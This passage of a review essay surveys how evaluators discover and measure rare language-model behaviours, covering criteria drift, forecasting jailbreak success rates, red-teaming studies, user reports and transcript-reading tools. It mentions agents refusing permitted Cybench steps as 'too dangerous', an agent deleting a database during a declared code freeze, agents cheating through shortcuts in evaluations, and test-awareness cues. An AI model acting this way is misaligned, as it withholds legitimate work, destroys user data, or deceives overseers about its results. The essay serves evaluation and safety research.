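People often decide what counts as a failure while they read outputs, though this section has so far assumed they already know. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. The paper's first author, Shreya Shankar, also co-wrote the 60–80% estimate, so the two sources aren't independent.

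The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes checks for them while the user gives outputs a thumbs up or down. The tool keeps the checks that agree best with the user's grades. Nine practitioners, recruited on Twitter, tried it over video calls for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They started with a prompt that asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets, and three changed the prompt.

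Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most items. Another participant became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". One participant admitted to giving an acceptable output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades.

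Criteria drift makes discovery take longer because the reader may have to reread old transcripts. If she decides at transcript 900 that invented discounts count as failures, rereading the earlier ones takes 75 hours, unless she builds a judge to do it.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before people judge outputs. Evidence from five people out of nine is too weak to support that claim, particularly when most were working on someone else's task for less than an hour. The researchers suspect that criteria wouldn't settle even with more time, and compare evaluators to judges in court, who keep refining a standard as cases come in. The sessions were too short to test this.

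Later studies also find that people's standards change, though not always for the same reason. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and a control idea showed that the raters' standards had shifted, separately from any change in the quality of the ideas. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored chatbot answers over three rounds and still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task. They relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Some of what looks like criteria drift may therefore be inconsistency, so an evaluator who changes her mind at transcript 900 may not be doing so because of anything she has learned.

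Tool designers have mostly accepted the idea. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats criteria drift as a fact and criticises several tools that make users state their criteria at the start. It adds that criteria found by reading aren't enough for scoring, because the rules have to cover every input, not just the ones someone noticed. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for using language models as judges, gives almost the opposite advice, which is to define the concept first and draw the criteria from earlier expert work. This makes sense for tasks like summarisation, where such work exists, but doesn't help with a behaviour no expert has described.

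### Forecasting rare behaviours

Evaluators might avoid much of this reading if small tests could predict what happens at large scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for making such predictions, developed mostly at Anthropic. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after perhaps a million attempts.

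The method starts by asking the model the same question many times and recording the share of answers that show the behaviour, which the researchers call the question's elicitation probability. Where possible, they calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A question that seems safe after one answer may turn out to have a probability of 0.1%. The researchers then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one question in $n$ exceeds, they find that

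$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\ln(-\ln Q(n))$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$, so $-\ln Q$ shrinks by the same factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose $Q$ is 0.1% for the riskiest question in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Another such step gives 3.1, so the riskiest question in 10,000 should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

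Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how risky the riskiest question would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

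The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), low estimates can hide real failures, and high ones can waste auditors' effort. For safety, it is better to err on the high side, as this method does. But all the "deployments" were simulated sets of questions from the same source as the test. Real users may ask different things, which the paper didn't study.

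The method can predict a behaviour that has not appeared in any test, but only if someone has defined that behaviour, because every elicitation probability depends on a yes-or-no check of each answer, such as whether it contains a particular keyword.

Newer methods also require evaluators to define the behaviour first. Angell and colleagues need 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate a rare harm because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for the difference. They still need a judge to decide what counts as harmful. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use fewer samples by concentrating on half-finished answers that look likely to end in the target event. They must also define that event first.

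The judge makes it possible to run experiments that are too large for human readers. Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from several models, or 3.13 million answers per model. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

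### When discovery is cheap

Finding a behaviour takes a lot of time when the behaviour is rare, the transcripts are long and a person has to read them. If any one of these conditions doesn't hold, it takes much less. Someone who reads 50 outputs has a 92% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 20, compared with under 10% for one that occurs once in 500. A new product with many common faults may therefore need only a morning's reading. If the outputs are one-line answers that take ten seconds each to read, a person can read 1,500 of them in about four hours.

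A clear specification can save evaluators from reading most runs. If an agent is supposed to leave a database unchanged, a program can compare the database before and after every run. The program would catch a deletion, 4,000 invented customer records, or a change nobody had imagined, and people would read only the runs it flagged. But most of what users want from an office agent is harder to specify.

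The figure of 125 hours also doesn't account for a reader's ability to look for everything at once. If an agent has ten unknown behaviours that each occur in one transcript in 500, the reader can expect to find the first after about 50 transcripts, or four hours. By the end of the 125 hours, she will probably have seen nine or ten of them, at about 13 hours each. Counting one of them with a judge takes 10 to 18 hours, including reading the transcripts it flags, so by this measure finding a behaviour takes no more time than counting it.

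This greatly affects $d$, the fraction of evaluation time spent on discovery. With one unknown behaviour and one judge, $d$ is about 90%. With ten behaviours and ten judges, it falls to between 41% and 56%, or less if the evaluator needs precise counts. Few teams would build all ten judges, since they can fix some of the failures immediately and ignore others. If they build only two, $d$ is around 80%.

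## Bringing behaviours out by hand: informal probing, experts, red teams and users

Well-chosen test situations can save evaluators more time than faster reading. Suppose an agent deletes data in a quarter of the runs that involve a code freeze, and one user in 500 declares a freeze. In ordinary traffic, the deletion appears in one transcript in 2,000, so a reader needs 5,990 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Reading them takes about 500 hours at five minutes each. A tester who declares a freeze in every run needs only 11 runs for the same chance, and reading those takes less than an hour.

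The tester has to think of a freeze first. Ideas like this come from testers' hunches, experts in the product's subject, lists of harms from an employer, and users who run into the problem themselves.

Van der Maden and colleagues give the broadest account of how product teams do this. They interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 and identified ten evaluation activities. The interviewees worked on products such as legal document analysis, clinical speech software and voice control for cars, and most of them built on models that other companies had trained.

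| Activity | What it involves | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal checks ("vibe checks") | Trying the system out without a fixed procedure | 12 |
| User feedback | Ratings, complaints and observed sessions | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Specialists who judge outputs and help set criteria | 15 |
| Automated tests | Leaderboards, text-similarity scores, language-model judges | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turning a word like "useful" into something people can check | 14 |
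| Choosing metrics | Picking numbers that the team can act on or explain | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Replacing one-off tests with shared ones | 11 |
| Agreeing on terms | Workshops on what the team is evaluating | 13 |
| Documentation | Prompt libraries, metric definitions, reference data | 6 |
| Advocacy | Persuading colleagues to support evaluation | 10 |

The first three activities are the most likely to turn up a behaviour that nobody was looking for. Much of the rest is neither discovery nor measurement. One participant described the work of winning support for evaluation as "95% communication". That figure is not a record of hours worked, but estimates of evaluators' time should include meetings.

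### Vibe checks

"Vibe check" is practitioners' term for trying a system out and judging the results by feel. Twelve of the 19 began their evaluations this way, and one called such checks irreplaceable, but only three could explain at all clearly what they did.

A data scientist who worked on law enforcement tools described how his informal check leads into a more formal test. He first types in prompts by hand to get a feel for the model and decide what to look for in its answers. Then he generates a larger batch, varying the model, the prompts and the settings that control how random the output is, and collects the responses in a spreadsheet for users to rate. Any discoveries he makes come mostly from the first step, which also shapes the rest.

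Another participant, a researcher at an educational platform, tried to work out why he liked or disliked each output and added the reasons to a list of "quality markers". He then asked a language model to evaluate new outputs using the list. He found the weak passages it picked out more useful than its numerical scores, and he made the final decisions himself.

The designer of a creative writing assistant scored characters' voices in what she called a gigantic spreadsheet. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and judged whether each line, said aloud, would sound like a real person and like the character she had in mind. She marked each result out of ten and compared the marks to find the best prompt. The marks were a matter of taste, but a colleague could rerun her prompts and say exactly where they disagreed.

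Van der Maden and colleagues argue that manual testing is a necessary adaptation to language models, whereas earlier researchers mostly treated it as a burden or as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. They give four reasons. First, companies train models for general use, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will work well in a particular product. Second, the same prompt may work only two times in five, and users can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. Third, teams often can't work out from familiar scores what to change, which the researchers call the results-actionability gap. Fourth, new evaluation frameworks can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth. The researchers would therefore rather help teams record and organise their informal checks than replace those checks.

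This is a good argument for having people look at outputs, especially for discovery, but a weaker one for vibe checks as most teams do them. Teams might also rely on these checks because they take little effort and deadlines are short, and the interviews would look much the same if that were the main reason.

One participant called his team's evaluation "not at all scientific". The researchers think practitioners underrate their own methods because they trained in quantitative ones. They may be right, but a colleague can't repeat a check that the tester can't describe. If a new model seems worse, the team can't easily tell whether the product has changed or the way it was tested. The researchers acknowledge that the interviews record only what people say they do, and nobody tested how many problems the vibe checks missed.

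The results also depend on who does the probing. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who told them it seemed really patronising. It hadn't seemed patronising to the team, who probably wouldn't have noticed the problem however much longer they tested it.

A vibe check takes very little time to start, since a few prompts are enough. It takes more time if nobody writes anything down, because the team has to start again with the next model.

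### What domain experts add

The people who build a product may not recognise some of its errors. A participant who worked on clinical speech software said that one wrong word could negate an entire report, but a software engineer may see nothing wrong with the sentence. Specialists such as lawyers and interior designers evaluated outputs for 15 of the 19 participants, and some also helped decide what to evaluate.

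*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collaboration. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, Szymanski worked with three developers at a university and recorded 70.8 hours of observation. The team was building a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching, and the experts were mainly consultants who already gave such advice in person.

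The developers first drafted evaluation criteria from guidance they found online, but found them too generic. Their project manager guessed that experts could raise the criteria from six out of ten to about nine. The team then ran three 90-minute workshops with two paid experts in each, using nine hours of expert time. The experts revised the criteria, compared the chatbot's answers with a language-model judge's scores, and then used the chatbot themselves.

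They made the criteria more descriptive and found answers they would have scored differently from the judge. But they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's scores changed, so most of their edits were small. Using the chatbot led to no major changes in the criteria, though it revealed several usability problems, which the workshops hadn't been set up to find.

Some experts also found it hard to remember to evaluate the criteria, because they kept thinking about what they would want from the chatbot. This was a nuisance for the workshop, but it might be useful in a search for unexpected behaviour, because an expert who is free to say what seems wrong with an answer isn't limited to the developers' list.

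The main difficulty was the experts' time and patience. Before the workshops, 18 paid experts had answered questions from a simulated instructor, producing more than 130 example dialogues, about seven per person. One expert could manage only two or three dialogues in a 15-to-20-minute sitting before the questions became repetitive. At that pace, 130 dialogues take 11 to 22 hours. That isn't much work in total, but the team needed 18 people to do it.

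Rating the finished chatbot was worse, because for each conversation an expert had to read the whole exchange, choose the relevant criteria, give a score and justify it. The team soon decided this was too tedious and had the developers do the rating, since they had seen in the workshops how experts judged. The developers could flag obvious mistakes, but they had originally turned to experts because they didn't know the subject well enough. A language-model judge compared the chatbot with another model.

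Szymanski and colleagues studied a single team and didn't count the problems that experts found but developers missed. Experts plausibly notice more within their own subject, but we can't tell from this study how much more. The experts also couldn't share everything they knew with the team. The developers gave up on recording real consultations, partly because recording might have damaged the trust between consultants and instructors.

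### Red teams and what they choose to try

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were doctoral students, and only three worked in industry.

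Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as exploration. Red teamers can't try every possible prompt, so they need a good way to search. They judged a search by how often it succeeded, how much ground it covered and how varied its prompts were. The other two treated red teaming as a way to detect a known kind of bad content, such as hate speech.

These red teamers' "exploration" was mostly a search for new inputs. To calculate a success rate, they had to define success beforehand, usually as a harmful answer of a recognised type. A search like this can find a thousand new prompts that all produce the same known failure, which helps the people who have to fix the model but doesn't reveal any new behaviour.

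The choice of harms is often quite personal. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, so they also inherited other researchers' categories of harm. One person concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about stigma, asked people for examples, read papers, and kept the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Large datasets could also lack variety. One participant found that most entries in a well-known dataset were rewordings of the same few harmful actions.

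Of two participants who collected real conversations between people and models, one fixed 22 categories of risk before the sessions began, and the other read what users had done and grouped it into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that fixed categories keep a study focused on its goals but may overlook unexpected harms, while categories drawn from the data can include those harms but depend more on the researcher's judgement.

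Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, so they would have missed anything that develops over a longer conversation. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, though one said that professionals have to judge some answers because machines can't do it reliably.

Testing in only one language can also hide a problem. A participant asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. In English, the model sarcastically warned that he would ruin his vision, but in Chinese it told him not to worry and to use the phone as much as he liked. Someone who tested only in English would conclude that the model was too harsh and miss that it was too relaxed in Chinese.

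Employers also narrow the search. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and outsourcing firms. One monitored a system that writes comments under social media posts. He and three colleagues each received a set of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those keywords, so they could work carefully and still never look at a problem outside the list.

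Ren and colleagues also found that companies often do red teaming just before release, when it is too late to influence the early design. Few of the red teamers drew on research about users. Asked whom they were trying to protect, the red teamers gave answers ranging from teenagers to people who easily believe others, and one person named only the company's customers.

Managers can also end a search early. A contractor's team got a system to produce fake news about weather disasters. The managers first thought the stories might attract attention on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The contractor thought the managers wanted the blue team, which defends the system, to win. This is one person's account, but any manager about to launch a product has some reason to want fewer problems reported.

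Neither study measured how many unexpected behaviours red teams find, or how many hours they need to find one. The interviewees were mostly doctoral students and young workers in China, so the studies are weak evidence about specialist teams at the largest AI developers. They do show that adding testers creates more material to review. One participant had helped run red-teaming competitions, one of which produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read.

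### How instructions steer the search

Red teamers usually receive written instructions, which affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. People carried out 38 of these and software carried out the rest. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some told red teamers to look for any harmful behaviour, while others named one area, such as medicine. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

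The researchers then tested the effect of instructions in a simulation with no human participants. They took five texts that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had used with human red teamers, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, from a broad category such as "physical harm" to a particular act. An AI attacker used each of the resulting 45 sets of instructions to produce 100 prompts, which went to five target models. This made 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 remained after technical failures. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful enough to count as a success.

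| Property of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definition of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

The best level of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For psychological harm, specific instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7% compared with 16.0% at the medium level. For harm to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 18.9% at the medium level to 15.3% with specific instructions.

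The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than they look. They come from comparing the original texts that had each feature with those that didn't, and there were only five texts, which also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may make a model more likely to refuse. A human red teamer might well react differently to it.

Changing the kind of harm in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. If 17% of attempts normally succeed, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. So two teams could report different results for the same model largely because their instructions differed. The researchers conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't rule out harms that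 participants weren't told to look for.

That conclusion seems right, though it follows from common sense almost as much as from the simulation. The experiment counted only successes at producing a harm that the instructions had already named. It couldn't measure how often red teamers notice something else along the way, which people may do more than the AI attackers did. Giving different testers different instructions, including at least one set that doesn't name a harm, is a precaution that adds almost no time to two weeks of testing.

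### What users report

Users put products in situations that developers didn't anticipate. In a study by van der Maden and colleagues, 17 of the 19 practitioners collected user feedback, often through thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Six doubted that such simple signals were very useful. One of the six worked on legal research software, where a thumbs down doesn't show which of several specific problems occurred.

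Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. This helps them count known problems, but the menu lists only reasons the developers thought of, so users can report an unexpected one only if there is also a box for free text. Teams learn more from written complaints and screenshots of frustrating moments, but users have to take the trouble to send them and someone has to read them.

Teams can also watch people use the product and ask them to think aloud. A researcher who worked on voice control for cars described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to what the person had asked for. The technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done what they wanted. A log would have recorded the response but not the user's reaction. Observed sessions take up staff time and reach only a few people, so they are poorly suited to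 finding rare behaviours.

Feedback from a live product also arrives after the behaviour has reached a customer. That may be acceptable for a clumsy answer, but Lemkin had already lost a database when he reported the problem to Replit.

### Failures that users never mention

Users can report only what they notice. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, to estimate how much users leave unreported. The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names.

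The researchers found failures in 62,557 of the conversations (63%). They called a failure visible if the user openly signalled a problem, such as with a complaint or a correction, and invisible otherwise.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |

The most common pattern is that the user leaves. In another common pattern, the model gives a fully confident wrong answer and the user accepts it. In a third, the model answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and neither the model nor the user mentions it.

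Language models did nearly all of the labelling. The two researchers first read transcripts, including 100 each in one round, and identified eight types of invisible failure. Three models then tagged every conversation for small signals, 50 about the AI's behaviour and 13 about the user's, such as an expression of frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether a failure had occurred and, if so, which type.

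The researchers chose this indirect method because it made the labels more consistent. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when they worked from the reports and 86% when they read the transcripts directly. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84 with the reports and 0.62 with the transcripts.

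The two models could agree and still be wrong. Both worked from the same report, which they had helped to write, so a mistake in the tags could easily lead both to the same wrong label. The agreement figures also compare the models only with each other, not with human readers. The 63% failure rate may therefore be too high or too low.

The share of invisible failures also needs careful interpretation, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain in the chat about the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. A user's departure can also be hard to interpret, since people leave both when they are disappointed and when they have what they came for.

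Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so this part of the study can't show whether people have become better at noticing mistakes.

User reports can efficiently uncover some behaviours even if users mention only 12% of failures. If a product has 10,000 runs a day and one in 500 fails, the team would receive two or three complaints a day at that rate. Finding such a failure by reading transcripts might take weeks. In practice, fewer people would send the team a complaint than complain in the chat, but the team needs only one good report to learn that the behaviour exists.

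The 12% is an average, though, and some kinds of failure may produce no complaints at all. In WildChat, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users often know the subject and can see that the code doesn't run. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar medicine has no similar way to notice the error. Even with a million users, the team might never learn of such an error unless someone who can check the answer reads the transcript.

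## Reading transcripts and naming failure modes

Evaluators can read the logs to find errors that no user has reported. Most teams can't read everything, so they read a sample, write notes on whatever looks wrong, and sort the notes into kinds of failure. They borrowed this method from qualitative research, where people use it to analyse material such as interviews.

### Choosing what to read

A random sample gives every transcript the same chance of selection, but a small one will probably miss anything rare. Husain and Shankar list four alternatives on hamel.dev. A team can take examples from clusters of similar transcripts, read those with extreme values, such as the slowest, have a classifier flag likely failures, or start from negative feedback. A classifier favours problems it can already detect, and feedback leaves out whatever users don't report. Husain and Shankar therefore advise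 teams to keep some random transcripts in every batch.

An agent's logs give evaluators more information for choosing which transcripts to read, because they record errors, step counts and often scores. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and six other organisations collected sampling rules that use this information.

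| Transcripts to read | What a reader is likely to find |
|---|---|
| Successes that took suspiciously few steps | An unintended shortcut, such as an answer left in a file the agent could open |
| Runs that ended close to the limit on messages or steps | Broken tools, a task that nobody could finish as set, or an agent repeating a failed command |
| Runs with tool errors | Missing software or permissions, and what the agent does when it is stuck |
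| Failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones | A faulty task or a mistake in the scoring |
| Tasks with mixed results over repeated attempts | An early choice that decides how the run ends |
| Scores just above or below the pass mark | Unclear criteria for passing |
| Rare but important cases, such as mental health crises | Failures that a random sample would hardly include |

Dubois and colleagues connect short successful runs with shortcuts, and runs near the limits with problems in the tools or the task. Most of the other entries in the right-hand column are plausible guesses. The rules come from current practice, not from an experiment that compared how many problems evaluators find with each one.

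Failure rates from a targeted sample can mislead. Suppose 1,000 runs include ten unusually short successes. An evaluator reads all ten and finds that the agent cheated in five. She also reads 40 of the remaining runs at random and finds no cheating. The agent cheated in 10% of the runs she read, but those five cases are 0.5% of all the runs. The overall rate is higher if the agent also cheated in any of the 950 runs she didn't read.

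Evaluators can also save time by reading only parts of a transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. Evaluators can cover more runs this way, but they can miss things in the parts they skip. If an agent deletes a table halfway through a run and doesn't mention it in its final message, someone who reads only the start and end will think the run was normal.

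It helps to read the tool outputs as well as the model's own text. AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, had error messages that showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". A model that read one had a strong hint that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, this was discovered only later.

### Notes, groups and when to stop

Researchers call the first stage of note-taking open coding. Husain and Shankar recommend on hamel.dev that a person who knows the product's subject read each transcript and write notes on any problems, without a list of categories. They also advise against working out causes at this stage, because people who wait to do so write better notes and get through more transcripts.

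The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault. If a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader should note the missing link even if the agent has no way to look it up. In a transcript with several errors, beginners should record only the first, since it may have caused the others. This makes reading faster, but a later, unrelated failure can go unrecorded.

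Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 transcripts before letting an AI assistant suggest failures, because its guesses could influence what the reader notices. The assistant can then search a pool of about 100 transcripts for failures similar to those the reader found, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. New kinds of failure will probably come mostly from the first 30, unless the reader also asks the assistant for transcripts that look different from those.

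The next stage is axial coding, in which the reader groups similar notes into named categories and counts them. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes this process at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for companies that rent out apartments. The team built a simple viewer with a space for notes beside each conversation. They wrote down anything undesirable, used a language model to turn the notes into a list of failure modes, and assigned each conversation to the modes that fitted. Three failure modes accounted for more than 60% of the problems.

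The table uses invented counts to show how such a result could come about. In this example, the team read 100 conversations and recorded 50 problems.

| Failure mode | A typical note | Problems | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | "Asks for the move-in date again" | 14 | 28% |
| Handoff to a person | "Renter asks for a human twice and doesn't get one" | 10 | 20% |
| Rescheduling | "Turned 'two weeks from now' into tomorrow" | 8 | 16% |
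| Five other modes | "Describes the wrong building" | 18 | 36% |

The top three modes make up 32 of the 50 problems, or 64%. This share depends partly on how the team draws the categories. Husain's "conversation flow" covers both missing context and awkward responses. If the team split its 14 cases into eight of missing context and six of awkward responses, the top three would be handoffs, missing context and rescheduling. Their share would be only 52%, with no change in the assistant's behaviour.

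The percentage for a single failure mode also depends on what the team divides by. Husain reports a 66% failure rate for requests that gave a relative date, such as a tour in two weeks. In the invented example, if eight of 12 such requests failed, the failures would be 67% of those requests, 16% of the problems and 8% of the conversations.

Once the team knew about the date problem, they wrote tests for it and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. They had found so many other problems that the fixes took several weeks. Reading 60 conversations at five minutes each takes five hours, so repairs probably took far more time than discovery in this case. But the most important failures were also very common, which made them quick to find, and a consultant's success story may not be typical.

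Husain and Shankar tell readers to review at least 100 transcripts and to stop when further ones no longer reveal new failure modes or change existing ones, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. This rule is practical for common failures but weak for rare ones, because a failure that occurs in one transcript in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100.

Teams typically repeat the review every two to four weeks, aiming to read at least 100 new transcripts each time, and Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 a week in between. Their advice implies that reading 100 short outputs takes between 1 and 2.5 hours. Long agent runs would take much longer.

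### Starting from the data or from ready-made metrics

Many teams instead start with standard scores for qualities such as helpfulness, toxicity or hallucination (making things up). Husain calls this the top-down approach and thinks it often misses problems specific to a product. He has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a helpfulness score while their users still struggled with basic tasks. A standard score might well drop when an assistant books a tour for the wrong day, but the team couldn't tell from the score that the problem was with dates.

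Husain goes too far when he calls generic metrics "worse than useless". He and Shankar accept on hamel.dev that such metrics can help a team choose which transcripts to read. They also say a team can write a test in advance when it knows exactly what it wants, for example that an assistant must never mention competitors. Two products are also hard to compare if each team uses only categories drawn from its own product's failures.

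*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), a small study, gives some idea of what happens when people receive categories beforehand. Six people, most of them software engineers or managers, each spent 30 minutes alone looking for failures with AdaTest++, a tool that uses a language model to suggest test inputs. Three tested a program that classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and received 13 topics on which it might be biased, such as age or body type. The other three tested a question-answering bot and received just two examples of its failures.

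The people given ready-made topics hardly explored at all. They picked a topic and generated tests for it, saving an average of 27.6 failing tests each, compared with 19.6 for those who tested the bot. But they created fewer topic folders of their own, an average of 3.3 compared with 5.6. The two groups had different systems and tasks, with only three people in each, so the topics may not explain the difference. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that ready-made categories make it quicker to find failures that fit them and give people less reason to look elsewhere.

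### From a surprise to a hypothesis

Researchers had tried to describe how people draw conclusions from odd outputs before evaluators began reading long agent transcripts. *What Did My AI Learn* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework based on sensemaking, the study of how people build an understanding from scattered information. The framework has four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment.

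One participant in the AdaTest++ study went through the first three stages. The surprise came when the participant was looking at suggested questions and noticed that the bot sometimes answered by repeating the question. The participant then made a folder for such cases, which served as a schema, or structure for sorting examples. While looking for a different failure, the participant happened to find more cases, which supported the hypothesis that the bot did this regularly. The same participant suspected that the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic, and kept adding "+ 5" to a sum to see when the bot would fail. Participants weren't asked to do the fourth stage, assessment, in which people decide what such findings mean for the model as a whole.

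Cabrera and colleagues used their framework to design AIFinnity, a program for analysing models that work with images and text. They asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model, and found that its workflow matched how the participants thought. This is fairly weak support for the framework, because people who use a program built around certain stages are likely to go through those stages.

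Later researchers have also adapted the account. The AdaTest++ participants who received topics mostly skipped the surprise stage and started with schemas. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the first stage as collecting examples and outputs. That description suits software that gathers examples automatically, but people still need expectations before anything can surprise them.

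Expectations vary a lot from person to person. One AdaTest++ participant wrote maths questions because a children's maths textbook was lying nearby, and another asked about restaurants in Seattle. The six participants created 27 topics in total, and only two overlapped. Some of that variety comes from the two different tasks, but it suggests that several readers would notice more than one reader would. Husain and Shankar would ideally have a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", write the notes. This makes the judgements more consistent, but the list of failures then includes only what that person finds odd.

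The data scientists who used AIFinnity could take in a picture and its caption at a glance. An agent's transcript may record hours of work, so it takes much longer to read enough of it to notice unexpected behaviour.

### Tools that answer a question

Software can search far more transcripts than a person can read, but most of it requires the user to specify what to look for. Inspect Scout, an open-source library that Dubois and colleagues use for their examples, runs a "scanner" over a collection of transcripts. The scanner can be a list of keywords, or instructions and a rubric for a language model. The scanner returns a label, count or score for each transcript or message, and a language-model scanner also explains its result and cites particular messages.

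Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this method on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges in which agents have to find hidden strings of text. The agents did worse than expected. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and found that agents sometimes refused steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through the task. They then built a scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so they replaced it with a language-model scanner that distinguished four degrees of refusal, including avoiding the task without openly refusing it.

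People had to notice the refusals before they could write either scanner. If they had started with a question about missing tools, Scout would have searched for tool errors, and they probably wouldn't have learned about the refusals. To catch more unexpected behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest starting a scanner with a broad request, such as to identify any errors, or including an "other" category in which the model explains whatever doesn't fit the rubric.

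Language-model scanners sometimes continue the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report something that isn't there. They often make mistakes on long transcripts, especially when they have to count things. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts and making the scanner cite the passage that supports each label, so a person can check it. They also advise revalidating the scanner whenever its underlying model changes.

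Docent is a more conversational tool from the research organisation Transluce. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) released it in March 2025 to speed up the analysis of agent transcripts. Each transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. The user supplies transcripts and asks a question in ordinary language, for example about the main reasons an agent fails on a certain benchmark. Docent returns what Transluce describes as a report of findings. Users can also group the transcripts that show each failure, then build a judge to count the failures that matter.

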